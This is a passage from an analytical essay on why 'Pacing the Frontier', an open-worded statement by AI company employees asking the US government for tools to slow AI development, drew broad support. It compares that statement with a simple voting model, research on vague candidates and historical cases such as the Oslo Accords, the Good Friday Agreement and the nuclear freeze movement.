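| Francesca Surraco, Anthropic | Damage to safety, jobs, democracy and the environment | Act now | Binding regulation |
| Grace Atwood, Anthropic | Commercial pressure crowds out safety | Not stated | Move effort into safety without reducing the pace of research |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | Bad actors or countries outside an agreement gain an advantage | Not stated | Enforceable international coordination that preserves the American lead |

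The middle column is mostly empty in the full set too. Only six of the 70 comments give a future period in years, ranging from two to ten. Many also name no particular danger, including one that reads, in full, "Think of all we love".

The commenters could make the same request despite their different views of AI's dangers and prospects. Those who do name a danger often name different ones. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the security skills of the best models but feared that even mediocre ones could attack hospitals around the clock. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that a badly designed slowdown would put AI in a few hands. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly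 40%. Weidinger's comment is conditional, so she could have written it even if she doubted that AI would prove so important.

The most common position on the remedy is the statement's own. Roughly fifteen comments call for an option, an ability or a framework for slowing down later. At least four go further and favour slowing down. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, was afraid of every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future, and Luke Bennett of Anthropic thought there was "nothing to lose" from slowing down collectively. Song and Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good if governments did it badly.

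Even so, Clyde and Sawyer can want the same tools, since they disagree only about a later decision. Clyde expects to need the tools soon. Sawyer thinks that if anyone does try to pace AI, they should have planned it before a crisis.

The commenters also disagreed about who should do the work, a question closer to the request itself. Schulman hoped that laboratories would start before the government got involved, while Surraco thought the risks too serious for voluntary commitments alone. An anonymous OpenAI employee wanted an effort "not tied to any individual country", although the request they had signed was addressed to the US government.

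Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, supported international cooperation but wanted "much more clarity" about what pacing meant. Atwood wrote that slowing down did not mean reducing the pace of research and development at all. Dean Ball said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Carroll thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban.

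These meanings could require different tools. To keep automated research from suddenly becoming ten times faster, a government would need a good measure of its speed. To enforce a ban, it would need inspectors who could find a hidden training run. Atwood's version might need only a way to check how much of its computing power each company used for safety. The signatories asked for support for developing tools, and a programme with a limited budget would have to choose which to build. They have postponed the question of when to slow down, but an official drafting that budget would have to answer part of it immediately.

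### Headlines about a slowdown

News organisations often described a stronger request than the signatories had made. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story published by ABC7, began by reporting that they had urged the government "to slow the pace" of AI development. Its next paragraph described the actual request, for help in developing tools. Notebookcheck's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, was similar, though the article's first sentence added "if necessary". Washenko's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026) used the word "regulation", which doesn't appear in the statement. A government could fund research on ways to verify training runs without regulating anybody.

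Other reporters were more careful. SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that the signatories thought the tools for a slowdown did not yet exist. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, wrote that the document was "not a call to stop".

CNN's version was true of Gao and Clyde but not of Hadfield, who had written that the pace of development was not yet dangerous. The stronger reading also appealed to some people who supported the statement. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), written by someone who had missed the chance to sign because of a holiday, endorsed the petition and argued for slowing development to give society time to adapt. According to Willison, the site listed 1,324 signatories by 2 August, 190 more than on the first evening. Anyone who signed after reading the headlines may have thought they were calling for a slowdown.

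On 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, demanding that they pause AI development and telling them that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button" (Sanders 2026). He also cited the companies' earlier promises, so his demand didn't depend entirely on the statement. "A pause button" is a fair description of one tool the signatories might want, but Sanders was asking for the pause itself, which they had carefully avoided doing. Song, a vice president at Meta, had written that deliberate pacing was a "potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need.

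## Why a statement can win more support than any policy that follows

People as far apart as Dawn Song and Leo Gao could both sign *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls only for tools. A law has to set a level of strictness, and whatever level it sets, some signatories may prefer the existing rules. A small model with five groups shows how this can happen.

### Five groups and one law

These numbers are invented for illustration. Strictness runs from 0 (no rules on AI) to 10 (a complete halt), and today's rules are at 1. Group A, perhaps a company that would accept slightly firmer rules, wants 2. B wants 4, C wants 5 and D wants 7. E, perhaps a campaign group, wants 10.

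A group supports a law if it is closer to the group's ideal than today's rules are. E also fears that after passing any law, politicians will treat the problem as solved and never pass a stronger one. This fear makes every law worth 5 points less to E, whatever the law contains.

A group's gain from a law is therefore its distance from today's rules minus its distance from the law, minus a further 5 for E. For example, today's rules are 9 points from E's ideal, and a law at 6.5 would be 3.5 points from it. E gains 9 − 3.5 − 5 = 0.5, so it narrowly supports the law.

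| Group | Ideal | Distance from today's rules | Gain from a law at 2 | Gain from a law at 5 | Gain from a law at 6.5 | Gain from a law at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −3.5 | −5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 5.5 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 9 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Groups in favour | | | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

All five groups can sign a statement in favor of rules "stricter than today", since every group's ideal is above 1. But no law has the support of all five, because A supports only laws below 3 and E supports only laws above 6. A, B, C and D support a law between 1 and 3, only B, C and D support one between 3 and 6, and B, C, D and E support one between 6 and 7.

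So a compromise in the middle keeps the support of fewer groups than a law on either side of it. The law at 5 is C's ideal, and the five groups' total gain is highest there. A parliament with one vote per group would pass it by three to two, but the coalition behind the statement would still lose its most cautious and most ambitious members.

E's fear is the main reason a law loses support. If a law took less than 2 extra points from E instead of 5, a law just below 3 would keep everyone's support.

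In the model, all groups have equal weight, nobody changes their mind or offers anything in return for a vote, and every law works exactly as written. The model also has only one scale, so A can't accept strict audits in exchange for lighter limits on computation, although real bills often contain such bargains.

### Guessing which law will come

People usually sign a statement before anyone has written the law, so their decision depends on which law they expect. Suppose the law will be either 2 or 6.5, and each signature helps bring it about. B, C and D gain from either law, so they can sign without worrying about which one it will be.

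A gains 1 from the laxer law and loses 3.5 from the stricter one. If A thinks the laxer law has probability p, it should sign only if p > 3.5 × (1 − p), which means p must be above about 78%. E loses 4 from the laxer law and gains 0.5 from the stricter one, so it should sign only if it is more than about 89% sure of the stricter law.

Both will sign only if A thinks the laxer law very likely and E thinks it very unlikely, so one of them will regret signing whichever law passes.

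Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) describes a poor country that can have a free bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens consider the country's old way of life backward and expect an influx of foreign goods and techniques to end it. Others love the old way of life and expect only a little extra traffic. Everybody wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that this unanimity gives the organisation offering to build it no reason to do so.

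He also gives a short proof that such cases are easy to construct. Suppose one plan leads to outcome X if some event happens and to outcome Y if it doesn't, while a second plan does the reverse. Someone who gives the event a probability of p prefers the first plan whenever (2p − 1) × (value of X − value of Y) is positive. Both factors are positive for someone who thinks the event likely and prefers X, and both are negative for someone who thinks it unlikely and prefers Y, so the product is positive in either case. The two people choose the same plan although they disagree about what will happen and what would be good.

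Mongin counts unanimity as spurious whenever people share a preference but not their reasons for it. This seems too broad, because it would include Sunstein's legislators, who protect endangered species for different reasons. One legislator can be right that species are a source of medicines, and another can be right that we have duties to nature. But the citizens who want the bridge, like A and E, have incompatible forecasts, so some of them are bound to be disappointed.

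### Vague candidates

Voters also face candidates who haven't said exactly what they will do. Shepsle (1972), in *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, treated a vague position as a lottery over policies. Suppose a voter's ideal policy is 5 on a numerical scale. The incumbent promises 3, and the challenger is equally likely to choose 1 or 5. A voter who measures loss by distance loses 2 points on average with either candidate. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the voter loses 4 points with the incumbent and an average of 8 with the challenger. So vagueness appeals only to voters who like a gamble, and Aragones and Postlewaite (1999), in *Ambiguity in Election Games*, consider it questionable to assume that a majority does.

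In the five-group model, each group's loss is measured by distance. If A's losses instead grew with the square of the distance, A would sign only if it were more than 95% sure that the laxer law would follow.

Aragones and Postlewaite found that cautious voters can also prefer a vague candidate when the policies don't lie along a line. For example, suppose voters in three cities of equal size each badly want their own city to become the capital. If one candidate names a city and the other only rules that city out, voters in the remaining two cities still have some hope, and the second candidate wins two thirds of the vote. If a voter's own city scores 1 and the worst choice scores 0, an even chance of getting their own city is worth at least 0.5, so it beats the certainty of any other city they value at less than 0.5. The winner must then choose a capital, and half of the people who elected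 that candidate won't get their own city.

Benjamin Page doubted the lottery theory and argued in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity* (1976) that candidates play down specific policies because they divide people, and draw attention to things nearly everyone wants, such as peace, prosperity and honest government. This describes the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* better than a lottery does. Page also considered whether voters project their own views onto a vague candidate, but saw no obvious reason why hopeful guesses would outweigh suspicious ones.

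*The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) tested this in a survey experiment. In August 2007, a nationally representative sample of 1,001 American adults was asked how much the government should spend on services such as health and education. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale, from a large increase in services to a large decrease, and then chose between two candidates. One took an exact position, such as a medium increase. The other typically promised to increase or decrease services without saying how much, a promise that covered three of the seven points. Half the respondents saw candidates identified only by letters, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

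Averaged across match-ups, respondents chose the vague candidate 50% of the time, with or without party labels. How close a candidate was to their own view mattered far more than vagueness. Without party labels, support for the vague candidate ranged from 4% when the precise candidate was much closer to the respondent's view to 94% when the vague candidate was much closer. Respondents halfway between the two preferred the vague candidate by 64% to 36%. But when the candidates differed only in vagueness, with the precise one at the exact middle of the vague one's range, only 32% chose the vague one.

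Tomz and Van Houweling also showed many of the same people a precise candidate at the midpoint of the vague one's range, to see whose vote would change. Vagueness raised support for candidates without party labels by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and for candidates with labels by 2.1 points. It raised support by 5.3 points among voters from the candidate's own party and made no net difference among voters from the other party. The own-party result depends on very few people. Of the 14 who rejected their party's precise candidate, seven supported the vague one, while one of the other 100 supported the precise candidate but not the vague one.

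The results give Shepsle some support, because respondents who disliked risk were 9 percentage points less likely to choose a vague candidate without a party label. Page's doubt about projection was not borne out, because hope outweighed suspicion in this experiment. Respondents guessed that a vague candidate from their own party stood 0.32 scale points closer to them than the middle of the candidate's range. They placed vague opponents only 0.11 points further away, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

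Signatories who trust a statement's organisers may be hopeful in the same way, which could explain how A and E each become so sure that the law will suit them. But the vague candidates covered only 43% of the scale, whereas "stricter than today" covers 90% in the five-group model. Tomz and Van Houweling warn that voters may shun a candidate who is totally vague. Their respondents were also choosing between two candidates, while someone who dislikes a petition can refuse to sign.

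Later experiments disagree about how much vagueness helps. Simas, in *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, studied Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care before the 2020 presidential election. The unclear position gave her little or no advantage over two Democratic rivals and hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents. In a laboratory experiment, *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences* (2022) found that vague platforms won notable support, and that voters away from the centre liked them more when one candidate was a known centrist. A and E are like those voters when the likely alternative to an open statement is a law at 5.

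### What could keep all five together

Now suppose that inaction becomes 4 points worse for every group, perhaps because an accident has frightened them all, and that any law prevents this loss. Every gain in the table rises by 4. A then accepts any law below 7 and E accepts any law above 2, so every law between 2 and 7 has the support of all five groups. A shared loss of slightly more than 1.5 points would be enough for all five to support a narrow range of laws around 4.5.

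It matters which group feels the cost. If only E felt it, E would accept a law above 2 but A would still refuse one above 3, so the coalition could stay together only behind a weak law. If only A felt it, the law would have to be between 6 and 7. The group that fears inaction more makes the concessions. In the real debate, this fear is very unevenly spread, as the 2023 forecasting project showed. The assumption that any law, however weak, would remove the whole cost is also unrealistic.

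When a range of laws is acceptable, somebody still has to choose one. With the extra cost of 4, A could draft a law just above 2 and keep everyone's support, and E could do the same with a law just below 7. Who drafts the law matters even more when a simple majority is enough to pass it. Without the extra cost, and if three of the five groups can pass a law, A, B, C and D could each get their exact ideal by writing the only bill, and E could get a law just below 9.

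Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, used school budgets to show that the drafter of a proposal can demand more when the fallback is worse for voters. In their model, an official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters can only accept it or fall back on an amount fixed by law. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $100 per household and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is zero, the official can get almost $200. If it is $80, the official can get only $120.

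A 1987 change to the fallback for Oregon school district budgets provided a test. Before the change, the fallback was often zero or very low, and from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. A frightening accident would have the opposite effect on AI policy, making today's rules a worse fallback and strengthening whoever has a bill ready.

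A better fallback may not protect voters if the drafter can make several proposals in turn. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows in a formal model that such a drafter gets her favourite outcome from any starting point if the range of possible policies is rich enough.

E's fear of foreclosure has a similar logic. Suppose C has the deciding vote. Today's rules are 4 points from C's ideal, so C would accept any law below 9. A law at 4 would be only 1 point from C's ideal, so once it passed, C would accept nothing above 6. If E expects to write the next bill, it has good reason to wait. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, model this choice and find that reformers should hold back if they expect to have a willing partner later, but take what they can get now if they expect deadlock.

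Buisseret and Bernhardt give two examples of reformers who opposed partial reforms. In 1969 Michael Foot and other left-wing Labour politicians helped defeat a plan to weaken the House of Lords, partly because Foot feared a reformed chamber would last longer. In 2009 a grassroots environmental coalition opposed an American climate bill because the public might think it had solved the problem. Neither group soon got what it wanted. The House of Lords still exists, and the climate bill failed in the Senate without a stronger one taking its place.

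Opponents of strict rules can use the same reasoning. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite historians who see Britain's Reform Act of 1867, passed by a Conservative government, as an early concession that delayed further reform for nearly 20 years. A might likewise back a weak AI law to prevent a stronger one. A law that expires unless parliament renews it would ease E's fear, because the alternative to renewal would again be the weak old rules.

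The five groups would have much less to fight over if each could act separately. When every member must adopt an identical policy, an international agreement has to demand less as more countries join. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that this commonly assumed trade-off depends on that requirement. If eleven countries vote on a single pollution limit, the sixth most willing country decides it. If only the five most willing countries join, the third decides it, and the limit is stricter. When members can accept different limits, a reluctant country can join without weakening the other members' commitments. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer worked this way, and the members that brought it into force in 1989 accounted for 82% of world consumption of those chemicals.

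Separate commitments work well for measures that do some good even when others do less. One AI company's audits are useful even if its rival carries out fewer, just as one country's pollution cuts help even if its neighbour cuts less. Separate commitments work badly for a halt, because if a single laboratory could cause the catastrophe E fears, E's own restraint achieves little while A keeps building under a rule of 2.

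## What peace agreements, treaties and the nuclear freeze show

AI statements are too recent for anyone to know how well open wording lasts, but peace negotiators have used it for decades. Israeli and Palestinian leaders signed the first Oslo Accord in September 1993, and the parties in Northern Ireland reached the Good Friday Agreement in April 1998. Both settlements left a dangerous question open, and the parties to each soon quarreled over what its words meant, but only the Good Friday Agreement lasted.

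### Oslo

The 1993 accord set up a Palestinian authority to govern parts of the West Bank and Gaza for up to five years. The negotiators couldn't settle Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders, so they listed them among the "remaining issues" for later talks. Those talks were to produce a permanent settlement based on United Nations Security Council Resolution 242. That 1967 resolution is also ambiguous. Its English text calls on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", which Israel reads as some of the territories and Arab governments read as all of them.

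The clauses that were supposed to take effect in the meantime were riskier than the list of remaining issues, which everybody could see was unfinished. In a second agreement, in September 1995, Israel promised to withdraw its forces in three further stages to "specified military locations", but nobody had defined those locations. Israel held that it alone could decide how much land each stage covered, while Palestinian leaders expected to control about 90% of the West Bank by the end. In 1997 Israel offered about 9% for the first stage, most of it land that Palestinians already partly controlled, and the Palestinian leaders refused. The two sides renegotiated the withdrawals in 1998 and again in 1999, and the third stage never took place.

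The 1995 agreement also barred both sides from any step that would "change the status" of the West Bank and Gaza. Palestinians thought this ruled out new settlement building, while Israel thought it covered only legal status. On Israel's reading, the agreement barred annexing land but not building houses on it. Between 1993 and 2000, the number of settlers in the West Bank, not counting East Jerusalem, rose from about 110,000 to about 190,000. A summit on the remaining issues failed in July 2000, and the second Palestinian uprising began that September.

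Brookings' early 2014 essay *When Ambiguity is Destructive* blames constructive ambiguity for the delays, the renegotiation and the unkept promises. Its best evidence comes from the earlier Camp David summit of 1978, where the leaders of Egypt and Israel signed two framework agreements. One had a clear end point, Israel's withdrawal from the whole Sinai Peninsula in return for security provisions, and it became a peace treaty the next year. The other dealt mainly with the Palestinians, and nobody implemented it.

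That comparison holds the negotiators and the date constant, but not the difficulty of the bargain, because Israel's prime minister was willing to give up Sinai but not the West Bank, and no Palestinians took part. The clear text may have been a sign that the parties had already found a deal.

Oslo also had violent opponents whom better drafting would not have stopped. An Israeli settler murdered 29 worshippers in Hebron in 1994, Hamas bombed Israeli buses, and an Israeli extremist assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995. If the negotiators had insisted on settling Jerusalem first, they might not have reached an accord.

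### Northern Ireland

In 2000 it was reasonable to expect the same ending in Belfast. Middle East Quarterly's *Ambiguity, Coping and Governance* (2000), a review of a book on Israeli policymaking, named Belfast and Jerusalem as places where "creative ambiguity" was failing to bring lasting peace. According to the review, critics of Oslo thought that ambiguity let leaders win their own people's support for an agreement and then break it.

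The open clause in Northern Ireland concerned the weapons of paramilitary groups, above all the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had fought to end British rule. The parties promised "to use any influence they may have" to bring about disarmament within two years of the referendums on the agreement, "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement". Most unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, thought that Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, should not enter the new government until the IRA began to disarm. Sinn Féin replied that it had promised only to use its influence, and that the agreement didn't make disarmament a condition for joining the government.

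The British prime minister, Tony Blair, had added to the confusion. On the day of the agreement he gave the unionist leader, David Trimble, a letter saying that in his view disarmament should begin "straight away". The letter helped Trimble accept the deal, but Sinn Féin had never agreed to what Blair wrote.

The clause produced one crisis after another. Ministers took office only in December 1999, and Britain suspended the new government ten weeks later because the IRA had not started to disarm. Trimble resigned as head of the government in July 2001. The IRA put its first weapons beyond use that October, but the government fell again a year later, after police accused republicans of running a spy ring inside it. In September 2005, more than five years after the target date, international monitors confirmed that the IRA had given up its arsenal. The government did not return until May 2007.

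The settlement outlasted the politicians who had risked the most for it. Trimble shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1998 and lost his seat in Parliament in 2005. The Democratic Unionist Party, which had opposed the agreement, overtook his party in 2003 and later shared power with Sinn Féin under revised terms. So a policy whose wording was left open can last even when the coalition behind it loses control.

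### What was different

The Northern Irish negotiators had settled their hardest constitutional question by agreeing that Northern Ireland would remain in the United Kingdom unless a majority of its people voted to leave. Unionists and republicans could argue for years about when to disarm because they knew how the territory's status would be decided. The questions left open at Oslo included the territory itself.

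Northern Ireland also had an independent commission on disarmament, led by the Canadian general John de Chastelain. It couldn't force anybody to disarm, but it could inspect weapons and report what it found. The Oslo Accords referred disputes to a joint Israeli-Palestinian committee and allowed arbitration only if both sides consented.

The lack of an arbiter also hurt Sierra Leone's Abidjan accord, a peace agreement of November 1996 that collapsed within months. For *Ambiguous Provisions of Peace Agreements*, Foday-Musa interviewed 40 people who took part in the process or knew it well, and more than 85% called key sections vague. The government expected the rebels to disarm first, the rebels expected political reform first, and a former peace monitor recalled that nobody could settle the point. But the interviewees were recalling events from more than 25 years earlier, and Foday-Musa found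 some of them through other interviewees. The accord may instead have failed because the country's army opposed it and seized power in May 1997, which a clearer text might not have prevented.

Outside governments had more authority over the Belfast settlement than over the Oslo process. Britain and Ireland had signed a treaty to support the settlement, and Britain could suspend the local government and run the province itself. The United States sponsored the Oslo process but governed neither side.

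The consequences of a breakdown also differed. When power-sharing stopped in Belfast, ministers from London kept the schools and hospitals running, and the main ceasefires largely held. Republicans also had gains to protect, including the early release of paramilitary prisoners. In the West Bank, the Israeli army stayed and settlements grew after the withdrawals stopped, so each year of delay left the Palestinians with less to negotiate over.

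In *Peace in Political Unsettlement*, Pospisil (2019) uses "formalised political unsettlement", a phrase he credits to the legal scholar Christine Bell, to describe agreements that move a conflict into shared institutions without resolving it. The phrase fits Northern Ireland well.

The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference decided the outcome. Israel was far stronger than the Palestinians and occupied the land in dispute, which may have mattered more than any committee. The comparison also can't show that ambiguity makes agreements fail, because both texts were ambiguous. It does refute the stronger claim that a settlement can't survive an ambiguous clause about something as serious as weapons.

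### Flexible and ambiguous are different

Researchers sometimes use "flexibility" to mean both vague language and clear terms that let parties leave or amend an agreement, so readers can easily mistake a finding about clear exit or amendment clauses for a finding about vague language. A lease that lets a tenant leave with one month's notice is flexible and completely clear, while one that requires "reasonable notice" is vague and may give the tenant no right to change its other terms.

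Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, studied mostly clauses of the clear kind. The sample was 50 ceasefires, all written in English, from civil wars between 1989 and 2008. Each agreement received a score from 0 to 5, with one point for each of the following:

- a clause allowing the parties to amend a particular provision
- a clause allowing them to amend the whole agreement
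- a plan for more talks on the issues it covered
- a plan for negotiations on other issues
- no clause declaring the agreement binding

The measure of failure was the first armed activity by a signatory that more than one side, or somebody outside the fighting, confirmed.

Counting from the day of signing, each extra point was associated with a 32% higher risk, at any given moment, that an intact agreement would be violated, though this result is statistically weak. The increase was 46% when counting from the day the ceasefire took effect, and the evidence was stronger. Park's explanation is that planned negotiations give fighters a reason to seize ground first, so they can bargain from a better position. A company that expects a limit on training runs next year has a similar reason to start its largest run now.

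Governments and rebels who don't trust each other may postpone more questions and also start shooting sooner, in which case the postponement needn't be what caused the shooting. Park tries to account for this by controlling for the timing of each agreement and several other factors, but warns against treating the result as causal. When flexibility is taken into account, the estimated reduction in the risk of violations from promises of outside enforcement falls only from 78% to about 70% in the model that counts from signing. Park goes too far in reporting that these promises no longer reduce violations, because the loss of statistical significance may just mean that the sample of 50 was too small.

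Joint committees look worse. Of the agreements that provided for one, 90% were violated, half of those within 11 days. Park could not tell whether the committees ever met.

A peace can survive a violated ceasefire. Northern Ireland had years of crises after its 1998 agreement, and a study that ended at the first one would have missed that the peace held.

### What governments do with weak wording

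The best evidence on how wording affects compliance comes from human rights. Negotiators normally use their vaguest language for the promises they least want to keep, so if governments then ignore those promises, nobody can tell whether the cause was the language or the difficulty of the task.

Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found that the Paris Principles largely avoided this problem. The Principles set out how a country should design a national human rights institution, an independent body that investigates abuses and advises on laws. Fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days in October 1991, and few of them expected to produce such a document. A working group of four drafted it behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. Two years later, the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged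 and without a vote.

The drafters made some recommendations firm and others weak almost by accident. The French and Australian delegations knew their own institutions, but hardly anybody knew the Latin American ones because, as one participant explained, "we didn't have Google". The drafters only weakly recommended the power to hear complaints from individuals, although 94% of existing institutions had it.

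Linos and Pegram recorded whether institutions in 107 countries had each of 22 safeguards. Both democracies and authoritarian states closely followed the firm recommendations, even though the whole text was non-binding. Weakly recommended safeguards did no better than those the text left out. In authoritarian states, weakly recommended safeguards were rarer in institutions founded after the meeting than in those founded before it. Linos and Pegram treat that comparison as more tentative because the countries may have differed in other ways.

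They think governments shift their effort towards whatever outsiders can check. A government that had done everything on the firm list could present itself as meeting the international standard. Some politicians pointed to the weak language as a reason to drop safeguards common in their region. The same could happen under an AI law that requires companies to publish a safety plan but only asks them to "make efforts" to protect whistleblowers. A company might publish an excellent plan and cut its whistleblower programme.

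Linos and Pegram count a provision as flexible if it is vague, optional or conditional, and they exclude formal escape clauses that a state has to invoke. That makes their study much more relevant than Park's to the debate about open wording. But they measured the design of institutions, and an institution with good formal powers may still do little for people in prison.

Ambiguity can help for a while and then become dangerous. In *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, the geographer Itay Fischhendler (2008) examined the water annex to the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan and found that the negotiators had left several points ambiguous on purpose. Some of the wording let each government reduce domestic opposition by presenting the treaty differently at home. Other parts let the two sides adjust the water supply in a crisis without reopening the treaty.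 For example, they were to cooperate in finding an additional 50 million cubic metres of water a year for Jordan, but the annex left open who would pay for it.

During the drought of 1998–99, Israel proposed to cut its water deliveries to Jordan, and Jordan objected that the treaty gave Israel no right to do so. *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (Fischhendler, 2008) argues that clarifying such points suddenly becomes much harder when both politics and the water supply are unstable, because the parties no longer see the question as only about water. Once a disagreement passes a certain threshold, it can quickly turn into a conflict.

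Because the treaty survived, this single case is evidence of how much trouble ambiguity can cause, but not of whether it destroys agreements. The main lesson for AI is that the meaning of a word is probably easiest to settle before an accident gives everybody a reason to fight over it.

All these studies start from completed agreements, so they leave out talks that broke down because one side insisted on clear terms. Agreements with firm wording seem easier to carry out once accepted, but this evidence can't show that the Israeli and Jordanian negotiators, or anyone else, would have done better by holding out for such wording.

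### When vague policies lead to experiments, and when to fights

Vague instructions don't always lead to a struggle. Matland (1995) argued in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* that the result depends on both how vague the policy is and how much people disagree. Combining these two factors gives four types of implementation.

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Clear policy | Administrative: officials carry out instructions, and results are fairly uniform | Political: people know what the policy requires, and whoever has more power decides whether it happens |
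| Vague policy | Experimental: results vary with the people and conditions in each place | Symbolic: the strongest local coalition decides what the policy means |

The American War on Poverty of the 1960s included both kinds of vague policy. Head Start was meant to prepare poor children for school, though nobody was sure how. Hardly anyone opposed the goal, so local centres could try different methods and researchers could compare them. The Community Action Program required the "maximum feasible participation" of the people it served. Some activists took this to mean that poor residents would control the money, while many mayors had assumed that they would control it themselves. The two groups fought over the new agencies in many cities until Congress gave local officials more power in 1967.

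When a policy is clear but contested, such as a law banning a certain weapon, its opponents know what they have lost and may refuse to comply. Political power then determines the outcome, according to the model as summarised in *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail* (Zahariadis and Exadaktylos, 2016). When a contested policy is vague, the outcome depends on the strength of local coalitions, so the same text can mean different things in different places.

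By this account, a law that requires "appropriate" safety testing for AI would lead to useful variety if companies and regulators wanted much the same thing, and to years of dispute if they didn't. It is hard to know in advance which will happen. Open wording can hide a conflict until somebody has to pay for the policy, so a programme that looks experimental when a legislature passes it may turn out to be symbolic. The model also predicts a struggle in both Belfast and the West Bank, but it doesn't predict that only one of the two agreements would survive.

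### The nuclear freeze

Treaties and laws have parties who must deal with each other again. The American nuclear freeze movement is more like the AI statements, because it began with a short text that anybody could sign. Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, wrote it in 1980, asking the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", and of the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them.

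The nuclear freeze could win support both from people who saw it as a first step toward abolishing nuclear weapons and from people who wanted nothing further because they thought the United States and the Soviet Union already had enough of them. In June 1982, perhaps a million people marched in New York, where the freeze was one of the main demands. That November, voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that held votes on them.

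Forsberg's text was clearer about which activities should stop than any of the four AI statements. It was much less clear about how inspectors would check for secret warhead production, or what Americans should do while the Soviet Union had not agreed, such as whether a supporter of a mutual freeze should vote against a new American missile.

Politicians used these gaps. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield proposed a resolution asking the two governments to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze, which turned a demand to stop into a goal for negotiations. Later that month Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner proposed a rival freeze at "equal and sharply reduced" levels. President Reagan, who opposed the movement, backed their version. He believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, so he could support a freeze that began only after both sides reached equal levels and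 still continue the build-up that the movement wanted to stop.

The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, after weeks of debate and amendments that weakened it. Later that month it released money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, with the help of members who had just voted for the freeze. They could claim to be consistent because the resolution was non-binding and the freeze was supposed to be mutual. The Senate set the freeze aside that October.

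Walter Mondale, who supported a nuclear freeze, lost the 1984 presidential election in 49 of the 50 states. The movement's members disagreed about whether to keep lobbying Congress, try more direct protest or take up other causes. Money and attention declined, and in 1987 the national campaign merged with SANE, an older peace group.

A stricter text might have ended the coalition sooner, because many people who wanted both superpowers to stop would not have signed a demand for America to cancel the MX alone. The campaign may still have influenced policy despite its decline. Reagan adopted a more conciliatory tone in 1984 and signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves, since Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow in the meantime and wanted arms control for his own reasons.

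The nuclear freeze campaign shows that a demand can be fairly precise about its goal and still leave politicians a great deal of freedom before that goal is reached. The campaign could say what it wanted both superpowers to do, but its allies in Congress needed to know how to vote on a missile before that happened.

### "Meaningful human control"

The longest-running dispute of this kind over AI itself is about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Countries have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

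The talks centre on the phrase "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes, the head of the British disarmament group Article 36, coined it in 2013, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Governments that would not support a ban could support meaningful human control. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box*, an article by international lawyers, notes that several countries showed immediate interest and suggests that the phrase's constructive ambiguity might help bridge their positions.

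Suppose a ship has a system that shoots down incoming missiles. One government may think human control is meaningful only if a sailor approves each shot, which would make the system too slow to be useful. Another may be satisfied if an officer switches it on for an hour in waters with no civilian ships. Both can endorse the phrase "meaningful human control". By 2016, Moyes acknowledged in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that different actors were using the phrase in different ways. One of the concept's originators later had to explain, in an article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that it referred to a set of processes and rules, not physical control of a weapon.

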